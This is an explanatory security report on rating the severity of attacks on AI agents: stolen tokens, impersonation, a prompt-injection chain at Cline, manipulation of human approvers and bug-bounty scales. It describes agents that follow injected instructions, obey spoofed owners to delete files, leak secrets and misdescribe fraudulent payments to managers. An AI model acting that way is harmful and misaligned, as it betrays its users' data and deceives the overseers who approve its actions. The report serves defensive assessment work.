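A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. People mostly use passwords, while agents mostly use keys and tokens. A key is a long string of characters that identifies a program, and it often works until somebody cancels it. An access token grants particular permissions for a limited time. A refresh token lets its holder get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

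Many of an agent's tokens represent delegated permissions. When a user connects an agent to a calendar, the calendar service prompts the user to approve or refuse the agent's access to read and change events. If the user approves, the service issues a token, which the agent sends with every request. This process usually follows the OAuth standard, so the user doesn't have to give the agent a password.

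A service that accepts OAuth tokens generally checks the token, not who presents it. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that a thief with these tokens needs neither a password nor a second login step, and is hard to detect because the service trusts the tokens.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 how credentials can leak from an agent. The team built an investment assistant from three agents: one that talked to customers and handed out tasks, one that read financial news, and one that managed share portfolios. It made two versions with the same instructions, models and tools, one on the open-source framework CrewAI and the other on AutoGen, also open source. It then ran nine attack scenarios on both.

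- In three scenarios, the attacker extracted the list of agents, their instructions or the descriptions of their tools.
- In one, the attacker used the news agent's web reader to reach a private server.
- In two, the attacker used the portfolio agent's ability to run code to steal credentials. One attack took files that the developer had left within the agent's reach, and the other took the access token of the cloud account on which the assistant ran.
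- In two, the attacker obtained other customers' transactions through flaws in the database tools.
- In the last, a hostile web page made the assistant send a customer's conversation history to the attacker.

Unit 42 concluded that most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, poor configuration and unsafe tools rather than from either framework. The comparison supports this fairly well because only the framework differed between the two versions. However, Unit 42 published no success rates, so the tests show that these harms are possible but not how likely they are.

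"Credential theft" is also too broad to be a rating. One of the stolen files might hold only the key to a single test database, whereas the cloud token could let the attacker act as the agent or its tools, or go on to take over the underlying infrastructure.

Kumar and colleagues later attacked the AutoGen version with four models. On a scale from 0 to 100, privacy was the riskiest of their seven domains, with an average of 65, and access control was the safest, at 11.25. The access control average is too low because one model hit software errors during that test and the team entered its result as zero, even though the errors don't show that the model was safe. Without that model, the average is 15, and the order of the domains stays the same.

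### Reach, lifetime and revocation

The theft of tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, shows that stealing one agent's credentials can expose many companies' data. Companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers used Drift's OAuth tokens to export large amounts of this data between August 8 and at least August 18, 2025. An analyst at Google told CyberScoop that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

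The attackers then searched the stolen records for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service. Larsen and colleagues believe this was the main purpose of the theft. They don't mention prompt injection, so the case is evidence of how useful an agent's credentials are to an attacker, but not of how easily an attacker can get them out of an agent.

Reach means the systems a credential opens and the actions it allows. An assessor should also look for credentials stored inside those systems. For example, a key that can only read customer support tickets is more serious if customers have pasted passwords into the tickets.

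Lifetime and speed of revocation together determine how long the thief can use the credential. If L is the time before it expires, D the time until somebody notices the theft, and R the time needed to cancel the credential, then:

time available to the thief = the smaller of L and D + R

If a company notices a theft after three days and needs two hours to respond, a stolen access token with one hour left gives the thief one hour of access, while a key without an expiry date gives 74 hours. If the thief also has a refresh token, the relevant lifetime is that of the refresh token, so a one-hour limit on the access token may offer no protection.

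Salesloft, which owns Drift, and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, at least 12 days after the thefts began. Revoking the tokens didn't cancel the other credentials that the attackers had found in the data. Each affected company had to find and replace those itself. Investigators didn't confirm until August 28 that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email integration on August 9.

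Short credential lifetimes help less when a thief can act quickly. A program can copy a customer list in minutes, and a thief with an administrator's token can create a new account that keeps working after the token expires. In these cases, a credential's reach should count for much more in the rating than its lifetime.

### Impersonation

Reports use "impersonation" for three situations, which differ in who or what accepts the false identity and whose authority the attacker gains.

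| Situation | What accepts the false identity | Authority the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as the user | A service or a colleague | The user's |
| Posing as a trusted agent | Another agent or a service | The trusted agent's |
| Outsider posing to the agent | The agent itself | The agent's own |

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal processes. According to TechInformed, a flaw in its AI platform let an attacker who knew only an employee's email address impersonate that employee and do anything the employee had permission to do. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gives the flaw a score of 9.3 and reports no known exploitation. Microsoft gave EchoLeak the same score, although it mainly let an attacker read data rather than take actions. NVD's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) files the ServiceNow flaw under "Execution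 with Unnecessary Privileges", which emphasizes how much authority the software had.

An attacker can also forge a user's action without taking over the account. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Another browser extension could fake the click that starts one of the agent's built-in tasks, making the agent read the user's mail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high by default and critical if the user had let the agent act without asking. With that permission, the same forged click makes the agent read the data silently.

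Impersonating a trusted agent matters most where several agents share work. Ordinary networked systems usually verify identity with cryptography. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that agents in many systems instead identify each other by the conversation and a description of each agent's role, both of which an attacker can fake. If a payments agent takes orders from a "manager agent", anyone who can send a convincing message in that role can order payments.

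### The confused deputy

When an outsider poses to the agent, the agent itself has all the authority the attacker needs. This is a form of an old problem in computer security, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, first published in 1988, tells the story of a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that rented out computer time:

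1. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators gave it permission to write there.
2. The company's billing records were in the same folder.
3. Users could name a file in which the compiler should save its debugging output.
4. One user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change it, but the compiler did.
5. The compiler wrote its output over the billing records and destroyed them.

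The compiler's code was correct until the operators gave it the extra permission. After that, it held authority from both the user and the operators and could not distinguish between them. Hardy's solution was to have the user pass the compiler a "capability", which both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so a user without that right would have had no capability to pass.

An agent that reads a hostile email likewise holds its owner's authority while receiving requests from both its owner and an attacker. One of Unit 42's database scenarios is an even closer match. A customer asked for another customer's transaction by number, and the tool fetched it because nothing checked whose it was. The request looked innocent, so a filter for prompt injection would probably have missed it.

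In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester impersonated an agent's owner on the chat service Discord by changing their display name to the owner's. In the channel where the agent already knew the owner, it compared account numbers and refused. But in a different channel, it accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and hand over administrator access.

When an attacker uses a false name to get an agent to act, the impact rating should depend on what the agent then does, such as deleting files or handing over a password. The false name affects how likely the attack is to succeed, and test results on this vary widely.

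- *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) tested text that posed as the user's own words. It succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time. The attackers' tasks came from the same pool as ordinary user tasks, so the test shows whether a model mistakes the source of a request, not whether it would carry out an obviously harmful one.
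- *SudoBench* (2026) tested agents whose software attached trustworthy labels to each document's source and each session's permissions. Documents with forged labels fooled the ten models in 25 of 300 runs. Six models never followed a forgery, but with only 15 runs for each type of forgery, their true rate could be as high as 18%.
- *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) planted a false claim of authority in the memory of agents on 45 model versions. The results ranged from almost complete obedience to almost none, and some models that ignored one wording followed another. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke its rules in 62% of runs even without the false claim.

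The large gap between the first two results suggests that labels from outside the model help, though the tasks and models also differed. The third result means an impersonation test needs a comparison without the false identity. Otherwise, a team may blame impersonation for something the agent would have done anyway.

Familiar names can make impersonation more effective. *ClawSafety* (2026) planted 40 secrets in a simulated workplace and sent the agent an attacker's email asking for them. The agent leaked all 40 when the workspace identified colleagues by name, but only 19 when it used job titles. The test covered only eight cases, but it suggests that an agent can treat a matching name as proof of identity.

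### Borrowed authority and missing logs

The severity of impersonation depends first on what the impersonated person can authorise. An attacker posing as a new employee may be able to book meeting rooms, while one posing as the head of finance may be able to approve a transfer. Job title is only a rough guide, since a junior engineer's account can sometimes change the software that every customer uses. Limits on transaction amounts and requirements for a second person's approval should lower the rating if somebody has tested them. If a false message persuades a colleague to act, the finding also involves manipulation, which needs its own rating.

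The second factor is whether a company can tell from its logs who really acted. Suppose J. Smith approves 300 invoices a month, and an attacker uses Smith's agent to approve three more. If the log records that the agent approved them after reading a particular email, the company can cancel them and look for other invoices linked to that email. If the log lists only Smith as the approver, the company has to check all 303, and Smith may have to prove that the false approvals came from someone else.

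In the Drift thefts, the attackers worked through Drift's own connection to Salesforce, so their queries could look like the agent's. They deleted some traces, but the logs survived. Larsen and colleagues published network addresses and program names that companies could use to tell the attackers' activity from Drift's. Agent logs are often less helpful. Kumar and colleagues found that long sequences of tool calls were hard to reconstruct without a record from each tool. When nobody can tell false actions from real ones, the team should rate the finding as if every action under that identity since the compromise were suspect.

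### One chain, several victims

The three categories often occur in sequence. For example, an attacker can pose as a website, get a login from the agent, and then use it to pose as the user and read the user's data. *LoginTrap* (2026) showed fake login prompts to web agents running on four models. The agents followed the prompt in 93% of tests on average and leaked sensitive information in 86%.

A longer chain reached the public in February 2026 through Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and an article linked by LWN explain how it developed:

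1. In December 2025, Cline set up an AI agent to sort bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands.
2. Instructions in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. The agent could not change Cline's source code, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published new releases.
3. By tampering with that storage, an attacker could reach the tokens that Cline used for publishing.
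4. A researcher reported the flaw on January 1, got no response, and made it public on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. For npm, a service from which developers install software, it deleted the wrong one.
5. On February 17, somebody used the remaining token to publish a release under Cline's name. It also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent, on users' computers. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later.

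The harm fell on developers who trusted Cline's name. The agent that sorted the bug reports lost nothing, and the stolen token did no damage until someone used it. An assessor who looked only at the sorting agent's official permissions to read the code and edit bug reports would have rated the finding far too low. More generally, Baek and colleagues note that an attack can enter an agent system in one place, compromise another part, and do its harm somewhere else.

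The finding deserved a high severity rating from the day the token was exposed, because the attacker chose what to put in the release and could have sent a password-stealing program to everyone who downloaded it. Cline called the actual impact low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the release contained no malicious code, which seems a fair assessment of what happened. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though the number of machines may be lower, and describes OpenClaw as having full access to the system.

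Cline believed it had dealt with the token because a management page showed no active tokens. Cline now tests whether a cancelled credential still works. Assessors should likewise record a revocation time in a rating only after someone has tried the old credential and seen it fail.

The Drift case ran in a different order, from stolen credentials to impersonation, data theft and then more stolen credentials. A team should record every stage but base the rating on the worst harm that the evidence supports, since adding up the stages would count one attack several times. If a company's stolen records contained a working key to its cloud servers, the team should rate whatever the key could open, but the chain ended with the data theft for a company whose records held only business phone numbers.

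## Rating influence over human decisions

A compromised agent can manipulate a person into taking a harmful action by giving them false or slanted information. Investigators can examine what the agent did after a deletion or theft, but after manipulation they may find only an ordinary action by someone authorized to take it. Whether manipulation succeeds also depends on how people react, which security tests rarely measure.

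### An attack that a person completes

Suppose a company uses an agent to prepare payments to suppliers, and a finance manager approves them. An attack could go as follows:

1. The attacker sends an invoice in the name of a real supplier. It gives a new bank account, and hidden text tells the agent to describe the change as already checked.
2. The agent reads the invoice while preparing the week's payments.
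3. In its summary, the agent writes that the supplier has changed banks, that accounts staff have confirmed the new details, and that payment is due today.
4. The manager reads the summary, not the invoice, and approves the payment.
5. The payment system checks whether the manager may approve this amount. She may, and the money goes to the attacker.

The agent used only tools it was permitted to use, and nobody stole a password. A test that counts only harmful tool calls could miss the attack, because the manager took the harmful step.

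The payment log records the right person, unlike the log in an impersonation case. But it doesn't record why she approved the payment, so an investigator who reads only the log will probably suspect her of carelessness or fraud. To link the payment to the attack, the investigator needs the invoice and the exact summary that appeared on her screen, and may never find the cause if the company kept neither.

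### Approvals, advice and social engineering

Manipulation takes three forms, and what an assessor should rate differs between them.

| Form | What the person does | What to rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by deception | Approves an action that the agent has misdescribed | The action that goes ahead |
| Biased advice | Picks an option that the agent has made look better than it is | The gap between that option and the one the person would otherwise have picked |
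| Social engineering | Gives up a secret, opens a link or runs a command at the agent's request | Whatever the attacker gains from it |

When an agent deceives someone into approving an action, the deception usually involves one person and one decision, though it may cause a very large loss. Biased advice can cause small losses for thousands of people. For example, an agent could recommend a poor insurance policy to every customer without ever asking anyone to approve anything.

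Social engineering can also target people outside the company. If a hijacked agent writes to a supplier from its owner's real address and mentions last week's order, the supplier has little reason to doubt the message and may not know that an agent wrote it. If the supplier replies with a password, the team should rate the finding as credential theft and list manipulation as the method.

Published lists don't always group these forms of influence together. Kumar and colleagues put biased recommendations under output quality, with factual errors and toxic language, but put social engineering and deceptive explanations under agent behaviour. Risk scores for agent behaviour reached 85 out of 100. A language model assigned the initial scores and the researchers reviewed the worst cases, but no users made decisions in the tests. The scores are evidence that agents produce manipulative text under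 attack, but they don't show how often people act on it.

### OWASP's entry on trust exploitation (ASI09)

OWASP lists this harm as Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), the ninth entry in its Agentic Top 10. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, the agent manipulates a person into performing "the final, audited action", which hides the agent's role from investigators. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes the result as unsafe or fraudulent approvals, and Microsoft also includes the extraction of sensitive information.

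Zealynx's *OWASP ASI09 Explained* attributes the attack's success to three human tendencies. People extend social trust to software that talks like a person. They defer to apparent authority, so a planted phrase such as "approved by the team" influences them when the agent repeats it. They also stop reading approval requests when they get too many.

PointGuard AI lists five patterns under the entry. Not all of them are manipulation in the sense of influence over a decision.

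| Pattern in ASI09 | What happens | How to classify the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient explainability | The user cannot question the reasoning behind an output | None yet; this is a weakness that makes manipulation easier |
| Missing confirmation | One prompt leads straight to an irreversible transfer, deletion or change of privileges | By the action, since nobody approved it |
| Emotional manipulation | Human-like cues persuade a user to reveal secrets or do something unsafe | Social engineering |
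| Fake explainability | The agent invents a plausible reason that hides a malicious purpose | Approval by deception or biased advice |
| Consent laundering through previews | Opening a supposedly read-only preview sets off an action | By the action, since the user agreed only to look |

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on the open-source agent, likewise groups missing confirmation with consent fatigue, its term for approving requests out of habit. Adding confirmation requests fixes the first problem but can worsen the second. Zealynx therefore recommends limiting requests per session, omitting them for trivial actions, and adding delays for important ones.

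The entry also includes attack scenarios. In the "helpful-assistant Trojan", a coding assistant suggests a quick fix that contains a malicious command. Invoice copilot fraud resembles the payment example above. In "weaponized explainability", an agent's false reasoning persuades an analyst to approve the deletion of a live database. PointGuard AI describes these as illustrations from production but identifies no victims or dates. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that polished explanations have misled operators into approving harmful actions. They name no incident for this entry, although they do for most of the others. Zealynx acknowledges that public disclosures under the ASI09 label are rare. The entry is therefore better evidence of how such an attack could work than of how often it happens.

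The Top 10 has a category for influence over people, ASI09, but none of the ten core risks in AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system, covers it. OWASP maps ASI09 mainly to Agent Identity Impersonation, with goal manipulation and access control violation as secondary matches. Impersonation is a poor fit for the payment example, where the company's own agent influenced its real manager and the false supplier name on the invoice only gave the attacker a way in. A slanted product recommendation might involve no false identity at all.

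### Trials with human participants

Security researchers have tested this area less than others. In 22 studies that attacked agents and published their materials, Baek and colleagues found less coverage of threats between humans and agents than of attacks on prompts, memory and tools. They caution that this describes only the studies they selected. The best measurements of people's choices come instead from trials in which researchers gave an AI system its goal.

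Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 people. Each worked through three hypothetical situations, which concerned either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. The procedure was the same each time:

1. The participant read about a user's needs and saw four options. One suited the user and the other three were harmful in different ways. For purchases, these were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but continuing fees.
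2. The participant rated every option from 1 to 10.
3. The participant discussed the choice with an agent built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns.
4. The participant rated the options again.

Each participant interacted with one of three agents, assigned at random. The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal, and its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the participant to one harmful option, 50 for either of the others and none for the best option. The third agent had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency. All three had the participant's personality profile.

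| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

A severity rating should use the difference from the neutral agent, because some people make a worse choice even after talking to that one. The difference is about 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems. The study's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 62.3% and 35.8%, which would make the difference about 27 points. The table uses the detailed results.

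People who used the manipulative agent also lost the help a working agent would have given them. The best option ended up as a top choice in 48% of purchase decisions with the neutral agent, but in only 15% with the manipulative one. An assessor who compares a compromised agent with having no agent would miss this part of the harm.

The list of tactics made almost no difference to these choices. This affects the likelihood rating, because an attacker who can plant a goal may not need any skill in persuasion. Participants also had trouble recognising the manipulation. In the purchase group, 86.8% of those who interacted with the manipulative agent called it helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. Adding the tactics raised that second share to 28.9%, so they made the manipulation easier to notice.

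The numbers are less precise than they look because the 114 decisions behind the 61.4% came from only 38 people, and three decisions by the same person are not independent. A separate analysis that accounted for this still found a large effect. "Towards a harmful option" also includes switching from one harmful option to another, so some of these participants did not initially favour the best option.

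Salvi and colleagues published a larger persuasion trial in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025. They had 900 people debate a question online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81.2% higher than against a human debater. That increase would raise an even chance to about 64%. Without those details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. The trial compared GPT-4 with a human persuader, not with neutral advice, and measured opinions that people could change without consequence. It supports the view that personal data makes an agent more persuasive, but an assessor can't use it to estimate losses.

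### From laboratory choices to real ones

Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study spent no money of their own and knew they were being studied. A real buyer might read reviews, ask a friend or put off the purchase. The products had no brand names, which people often rely on, and the rules required a long conversation with the agent. These differences suggest that 33 points is too high an estimate for an ordinary shop.

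Other differences could make the real effect larger. The researchers excluded people who reported physical or mental illness, some of whom might be easier to influence. Participants had never used the agent before, and someone who has had a year of good advice from an assistant may check its advice less. The trial also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The trial shows that a hidden goal can change choices substantially, but an assessor shouldn't use its percentages as a forecast for another product.

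Neither trial tested whether an agent can get approval by deceiving a busy employee, who may spend two seconds on a request and never talk to the agent. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examined that situation with modelled approvers instead of people. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent supplied a false description of its request, and 3% of the time when a trusted display showed the request's real effect and the approver compared it exactly with the task. But for an approver modelled to believe the agent's explanation whenever it was on screen, the trusted display helped only after the researchers removed the explanation.

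### Planted recommendations

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security team had found attempts to bias AI assistants in ordinary use, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it. If the assistant saves this to memory, it may favour the company in later, unrelated conversations.

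Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. The senders were ordinary businesses looking for customers, so the practice is closer to dishonest advertising than to a break-in. But the technique would work the same way for a fake pharmacy or a fraudulent investment scheme.

These figures measure attempts. They don't measure how many assistants kept the instruction, or how many people bought something different as a result. A team can use them as evidence that biased advice is likely to occur, but needs other data to estimate the size of its effect.

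### Estimating the loss

For biased advice, a rough estimate needs three numbers:

loss = people exposed × shift in their choices × loss per changed choice

If a compromised shopping assistant gives slanted advice to 10,000 users, the share who choose the worse product rises by 5 percentage points, and each changed choice costs the buyer $40, then:

10,000 × 0.05 × $40 = $20,000

"People exposed" means those who received the altered advice, which may be far fewer than everyone with an account. The shift is the difference in people's choices between a compromised agent and the same agent working normally. If 20% of 10,000 exposed users would have bought the worse product anyway and 25% now do, the attack changed 500 choices, not 2,500. The loss per changed choice is also a difference, so someone who pays $100 for a product worth $60 to them has lost $40.

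The shift is usually the least certain of the three. A 1-point shift would lower the loss to $4,000, and the 33-point shift from the purchase trial would raise it to $132,000. An assessor should report this range and the assumption behind each end. After discovering the compromise, the company can often measure the shift by comparing purchases by users who got the altered advice with purchases by similar users who didn't.

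The same formula can mislead when an agent gets approval by deception. If one finance manager has a 30% chance of approving a $200,000 payment, the formula gives an expected loss of $60,000, but the company would lose either $200,000 or nothing. The severity is therefore $200,000, and the 30% belongs in the likelihood. A 5-point shift among 10,000 shoppers belongs in the severity because it produces roughly 500 actual losses.

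Some losses can't sensibly be given a monetary value. If an agent steers patients away from a medicine they need, the assessor can still multiply the number of patients exposed by the change in how likely they are to take it, but should report the result as a number of patients and describe what could happen to them.

### Time to detection

The number of people exposed usually grows until somebody notices. If 1,000 users a day each ask the shopping assistant about one purchase, the example above corresponds to ten days of undetected bias.

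| Time to detection | Loss with a 5-point shift | Loss with a 1-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $2,000 | $400 |
| 10 days | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 30 days | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| 90 days | $180,000 | $36,000 |

A weaker bias can do more damage because it is harder to detect. If 20% of users normally choose the worse product, the daily figure typically varies by about 1.3 points in either direction by chance. Anyone monitoring it would notice a jump to 25% at once, but a rise to 21% would be within the normal variation. If the company catches the 5-point shift after ten days but misses the 1-point shift for 90, the larger shift costs $20,000 and the smaller one $36,000. A monthly average would reveal the smaller shift if the normal rate is stable and someone has recorded it.

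The table's figures apply when people make new decisions every day. If the same 10,000 people each make a single choice, such as picking a pension plan, the loss stops growing once all of them have chosen. But if a changed choice keeps costing money, the loss can grow even after the company has repaired the agent. If the $40 is a monthly fee, for example, the 500 affected customers lose another $20,000 every month until they cancel. For such choices, the rating should count the time until the company has told the people affected, not just until it has repaired the agent.

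### Whether the power to refuse lowers the rating

Some reviewers would rank manipulation low because the harm depends on a person's decision. An attacker who wants a hijacked agent to delete a database needs only the agent to obey, but an attacker who needs an approval must also fool a person. These reviewers would treat a bad decision as a problem of training or interface design. Zealynx reports that technical reviewers tend to dismiss ASI09 as "a UX problem, not a security problem" (UX means user experience). Microsoft's practice is partly consistent with this view, since it excludes altered output from its security severity scale.

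The ability to refuse is a safeguard when the person has another way to learn the facts. A doctor who has examined the patient can reject a bad suggestion. The finance manager in the payment example had only the agent's summary, which gave her no reason to refuse. Participants in the purchase trial were also free to ignore the agent, and they could see the full list of options, yet most of their decisions moved towards a harmful option.

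Those who rank manipulation high argue that it defeats human approval, which other safeguards depend on. Many companies let an agent send money or delete files only because a person must approve each action, and assessors lower the severity of other findings for the same reason. If an attacker can reliably obtain approvals, all those ratings are too low. Zealynx adds that each approval matters more as agents can do more in a single step, and that better models can't fully solve the problem because manipulation exploits human tendencies. Zealynx benefits from a high rating because it sells audits for this weakness, but the point about other safeguards still holds.

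The argument has two limits. First, even if human tendencies are fixed, the information people see can be changed. Zealynx recommends showing the recipient, amount and other details taken directly from the pending action, and results from the modelled approvers suggest that this can stop most deception if people use the display. Second, the argument applies only to decisions that protect something. Accepting a restaurant recommendation doesn't affect anyone's security, so for that kind of advice the loss estimate is a better guide than the principle.

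An approval step should therefore lower a rating only if the approver gets the facts from a source the agent cannot alter and a test has shown that the company's own staff notice mismatches. If either condition is not met, the team should rate the finding as if the agent could act without approval. In the payment example, the rating should then reflect the full amount the manager can approve. A second approver who reads the same summary adds little protection. Calling the supplier at a number the company already had on file would probably have stopped the payment.

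## Assigning a severity level: company scales and bounty payments

A company that receives many reports about its AI products has to give each one a label or a number before engineers can decide what to fix first. Microsoft assigns severity levels. Google runs a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, and the amount depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI sets conditions that a report must meet to qualify for a reward.

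Two hypothetical findings make these schemes easier to compare. Both concern the same personal assistant, and both attacks work in eight out of ten tests.

- The theft finding: an attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions. The next time the user asks about new mail, the assistant sends the contents of other emails to the attacker.
- The advice finding: hidden text on a web page adds an entry to the assistant's memory. Whenever the user later asks about savings, the assistant recommends a fund with unusually high fees.

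### Microsoft's severity levels

Microsoft rates flaws in its AI systems as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, and considers how easy they are to exploit. For prompt injection, the level depends on what the attacker achieves and whether the victim has to do anything.

| What the attacker achieves | What the victim has to do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions as that user | Nothing (zero-click) | Critical |
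| Steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions as that user | Click at least once | Important |
| Influences the model's output | Not specified | None; a "content-related issue" |

The theft finding is Critical if the assessor counts the user's question about new mail as ordinary use of the assistant. Microsoft took that view of EchoLeak, which also depended on an employee asking Copilot a question.

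The table separates Critical from Important by whether the user has to click, regardless of the size of the loss. Stealing trivial data without a click therefore rates higher than stealing payroll data with one. Elsewhere in the same document, Microsoft does take sensitivity into account. If an attacker gets a model to reveal what other users typed, the flaw is rated Important for confidential text and Low for general or public text. A company that borrows the scale could apply the same distinction to prompt injection.

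The advice finding gets no level, because Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately under its principles for responsible AI. In 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* announced higher severity ratings for manipulated responses that reached other users directly or fed into decisions affecting them. The later table keeps this rule only for poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model or its training data. It rates poisoning Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or generates content they see.

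The same bad investment tip is therefore Critical if the attacker planted it in the training data, but the scale doesn't cover it if it came from a web page. Some difference is reasonable, since a poisoned model can mislead everyone who uses it, while most injections affect a single response. But an entry planted in an agent's memory fits neither case, because it leaves the model unchanged and still affects every later conversation about savings. The table has no row for it.

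The boundary is also unclear when a person approves an action. Suppose a hijacked agent describes a fraudulent invoice as genuine and pays it once the finance manager clicks "approve". An assessor could rate this Important because it is a privileged action that takes one click. If the manager instead reads the same false description and makes the payment herself on the bank's website, the attacker has only influenced the agent's output, even though the company loses the same amount.

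In October 2026, Microsoft (2026) introduced another label for bounty reports, "Complete" or "Not Complete", which describes the report and does not rate harm.

### Google's price list

Google's earlier rules (Google, 2023) accepted some attacks on a model's output only if the output then changed the state of a victim's account or data. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover product features that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses them in an unexpected way.

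In October 2025, Google moved AI flaws into their own bounty programme. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, a flaw qualifies if interaction with a generative AI system is integral to it. The payment depends on the category of harm and the product's tier. Flagship products include Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Gmail. The standard tier includes AI Studio and Jules, and most other AI features fall into a third tier.

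| Category | Top base reward, flagship product | Compared with context manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions, which change a victim's account or data | $20,000 | 4 times |
| Theft of sensitive data | $15,000 | 3 times |
| Phishing enablement | $5,000 | Equal |
| Model theft | $5,000 | Equal |
| Context manipulation | $5,000 | Equal |

The two largest amounts come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) confirms them and gives the amounts for phishing and model theft. The amount for context manipulation comes from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. Bonuses for report quality and novelty can raise the top payment to $30,000.

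If a flaw fits both Google's security table and its abuse table, a single panel pays the higher of the two rewards. A researcher therefore does not earn more by describing one attack in several ways.

Google would pay up to $15,000 for the theft finding. The advice finding could earn up to $5,000, because the planted entry stays in the assistant's memory and SecurityWeek lists persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment as in scope. If the hidden text had changed only one answer, the finding would probably earn nothing. Google excludes prompt injections, alignment problems and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), but an injection that causes one of the listed harms can still qualify.

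### Payments as exchange rates

The price list probably doesn't show how much worse one harm is than another, because the ratios between payments change with the product. In flagship products, a rogue action pays four times as much as a context manipulation and a third more than data theft. In standard products, SecurityWeek reports $15,000 for both rogue actions and data theft. Yet changing someone's data does not obviously become less harmful, relative to stealing it, when the product is AI Studio instead of Gmail.

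A payment also has to make the search worthwhile for a researcher. Suppose researchers expect $100 an hour, and it takes them an average of 150 hours to find a way to steal data but only 50 to find a way to manipulate context. A company that wants reports of both would have to offer $15,000 and $5,000, respectively. Google offers these same amounts, and we can calculate them this way without assuming anything about harm.

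Budgets and workload also affect bounty payments. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, over 40% more than the year before. Yet Google cut rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser in May 2026. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google quadrupled the base reward for memory corruption to $2,000 in October, which *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as a partial reversal. The increase surely did not reflect an equal rise in the harm that a memory flaw can do to a Chrome user.

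Reading reports also costs money. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google temporarily stopped accepting product reports through its open-source bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. During a pause like this, a whole class of flaws earns no bounty, even though the flaws are as dangerous as before.

The order of rewards within a product tier is more informative than their ratios. It suggests that Google prioritizes changed accounts and stolen data over manipulated context. A company with different assets could reasonably choose another order. A hospital, for example, might care more about one leaked patient record than a deleted calendar.

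### OpenAI's threshold for reproducible attacks

OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for harms that might not count as security vulnerabilities. For agents, it covers three kinds of report:

- An attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time.
- An OpenAI agent performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale.
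- An OpenAI agent performs some other potentially harmful action, and the report shows "plausible and material harm".

The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, including those that only make a model rude or get it to produce information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they directly harm users and have a specific remedy.

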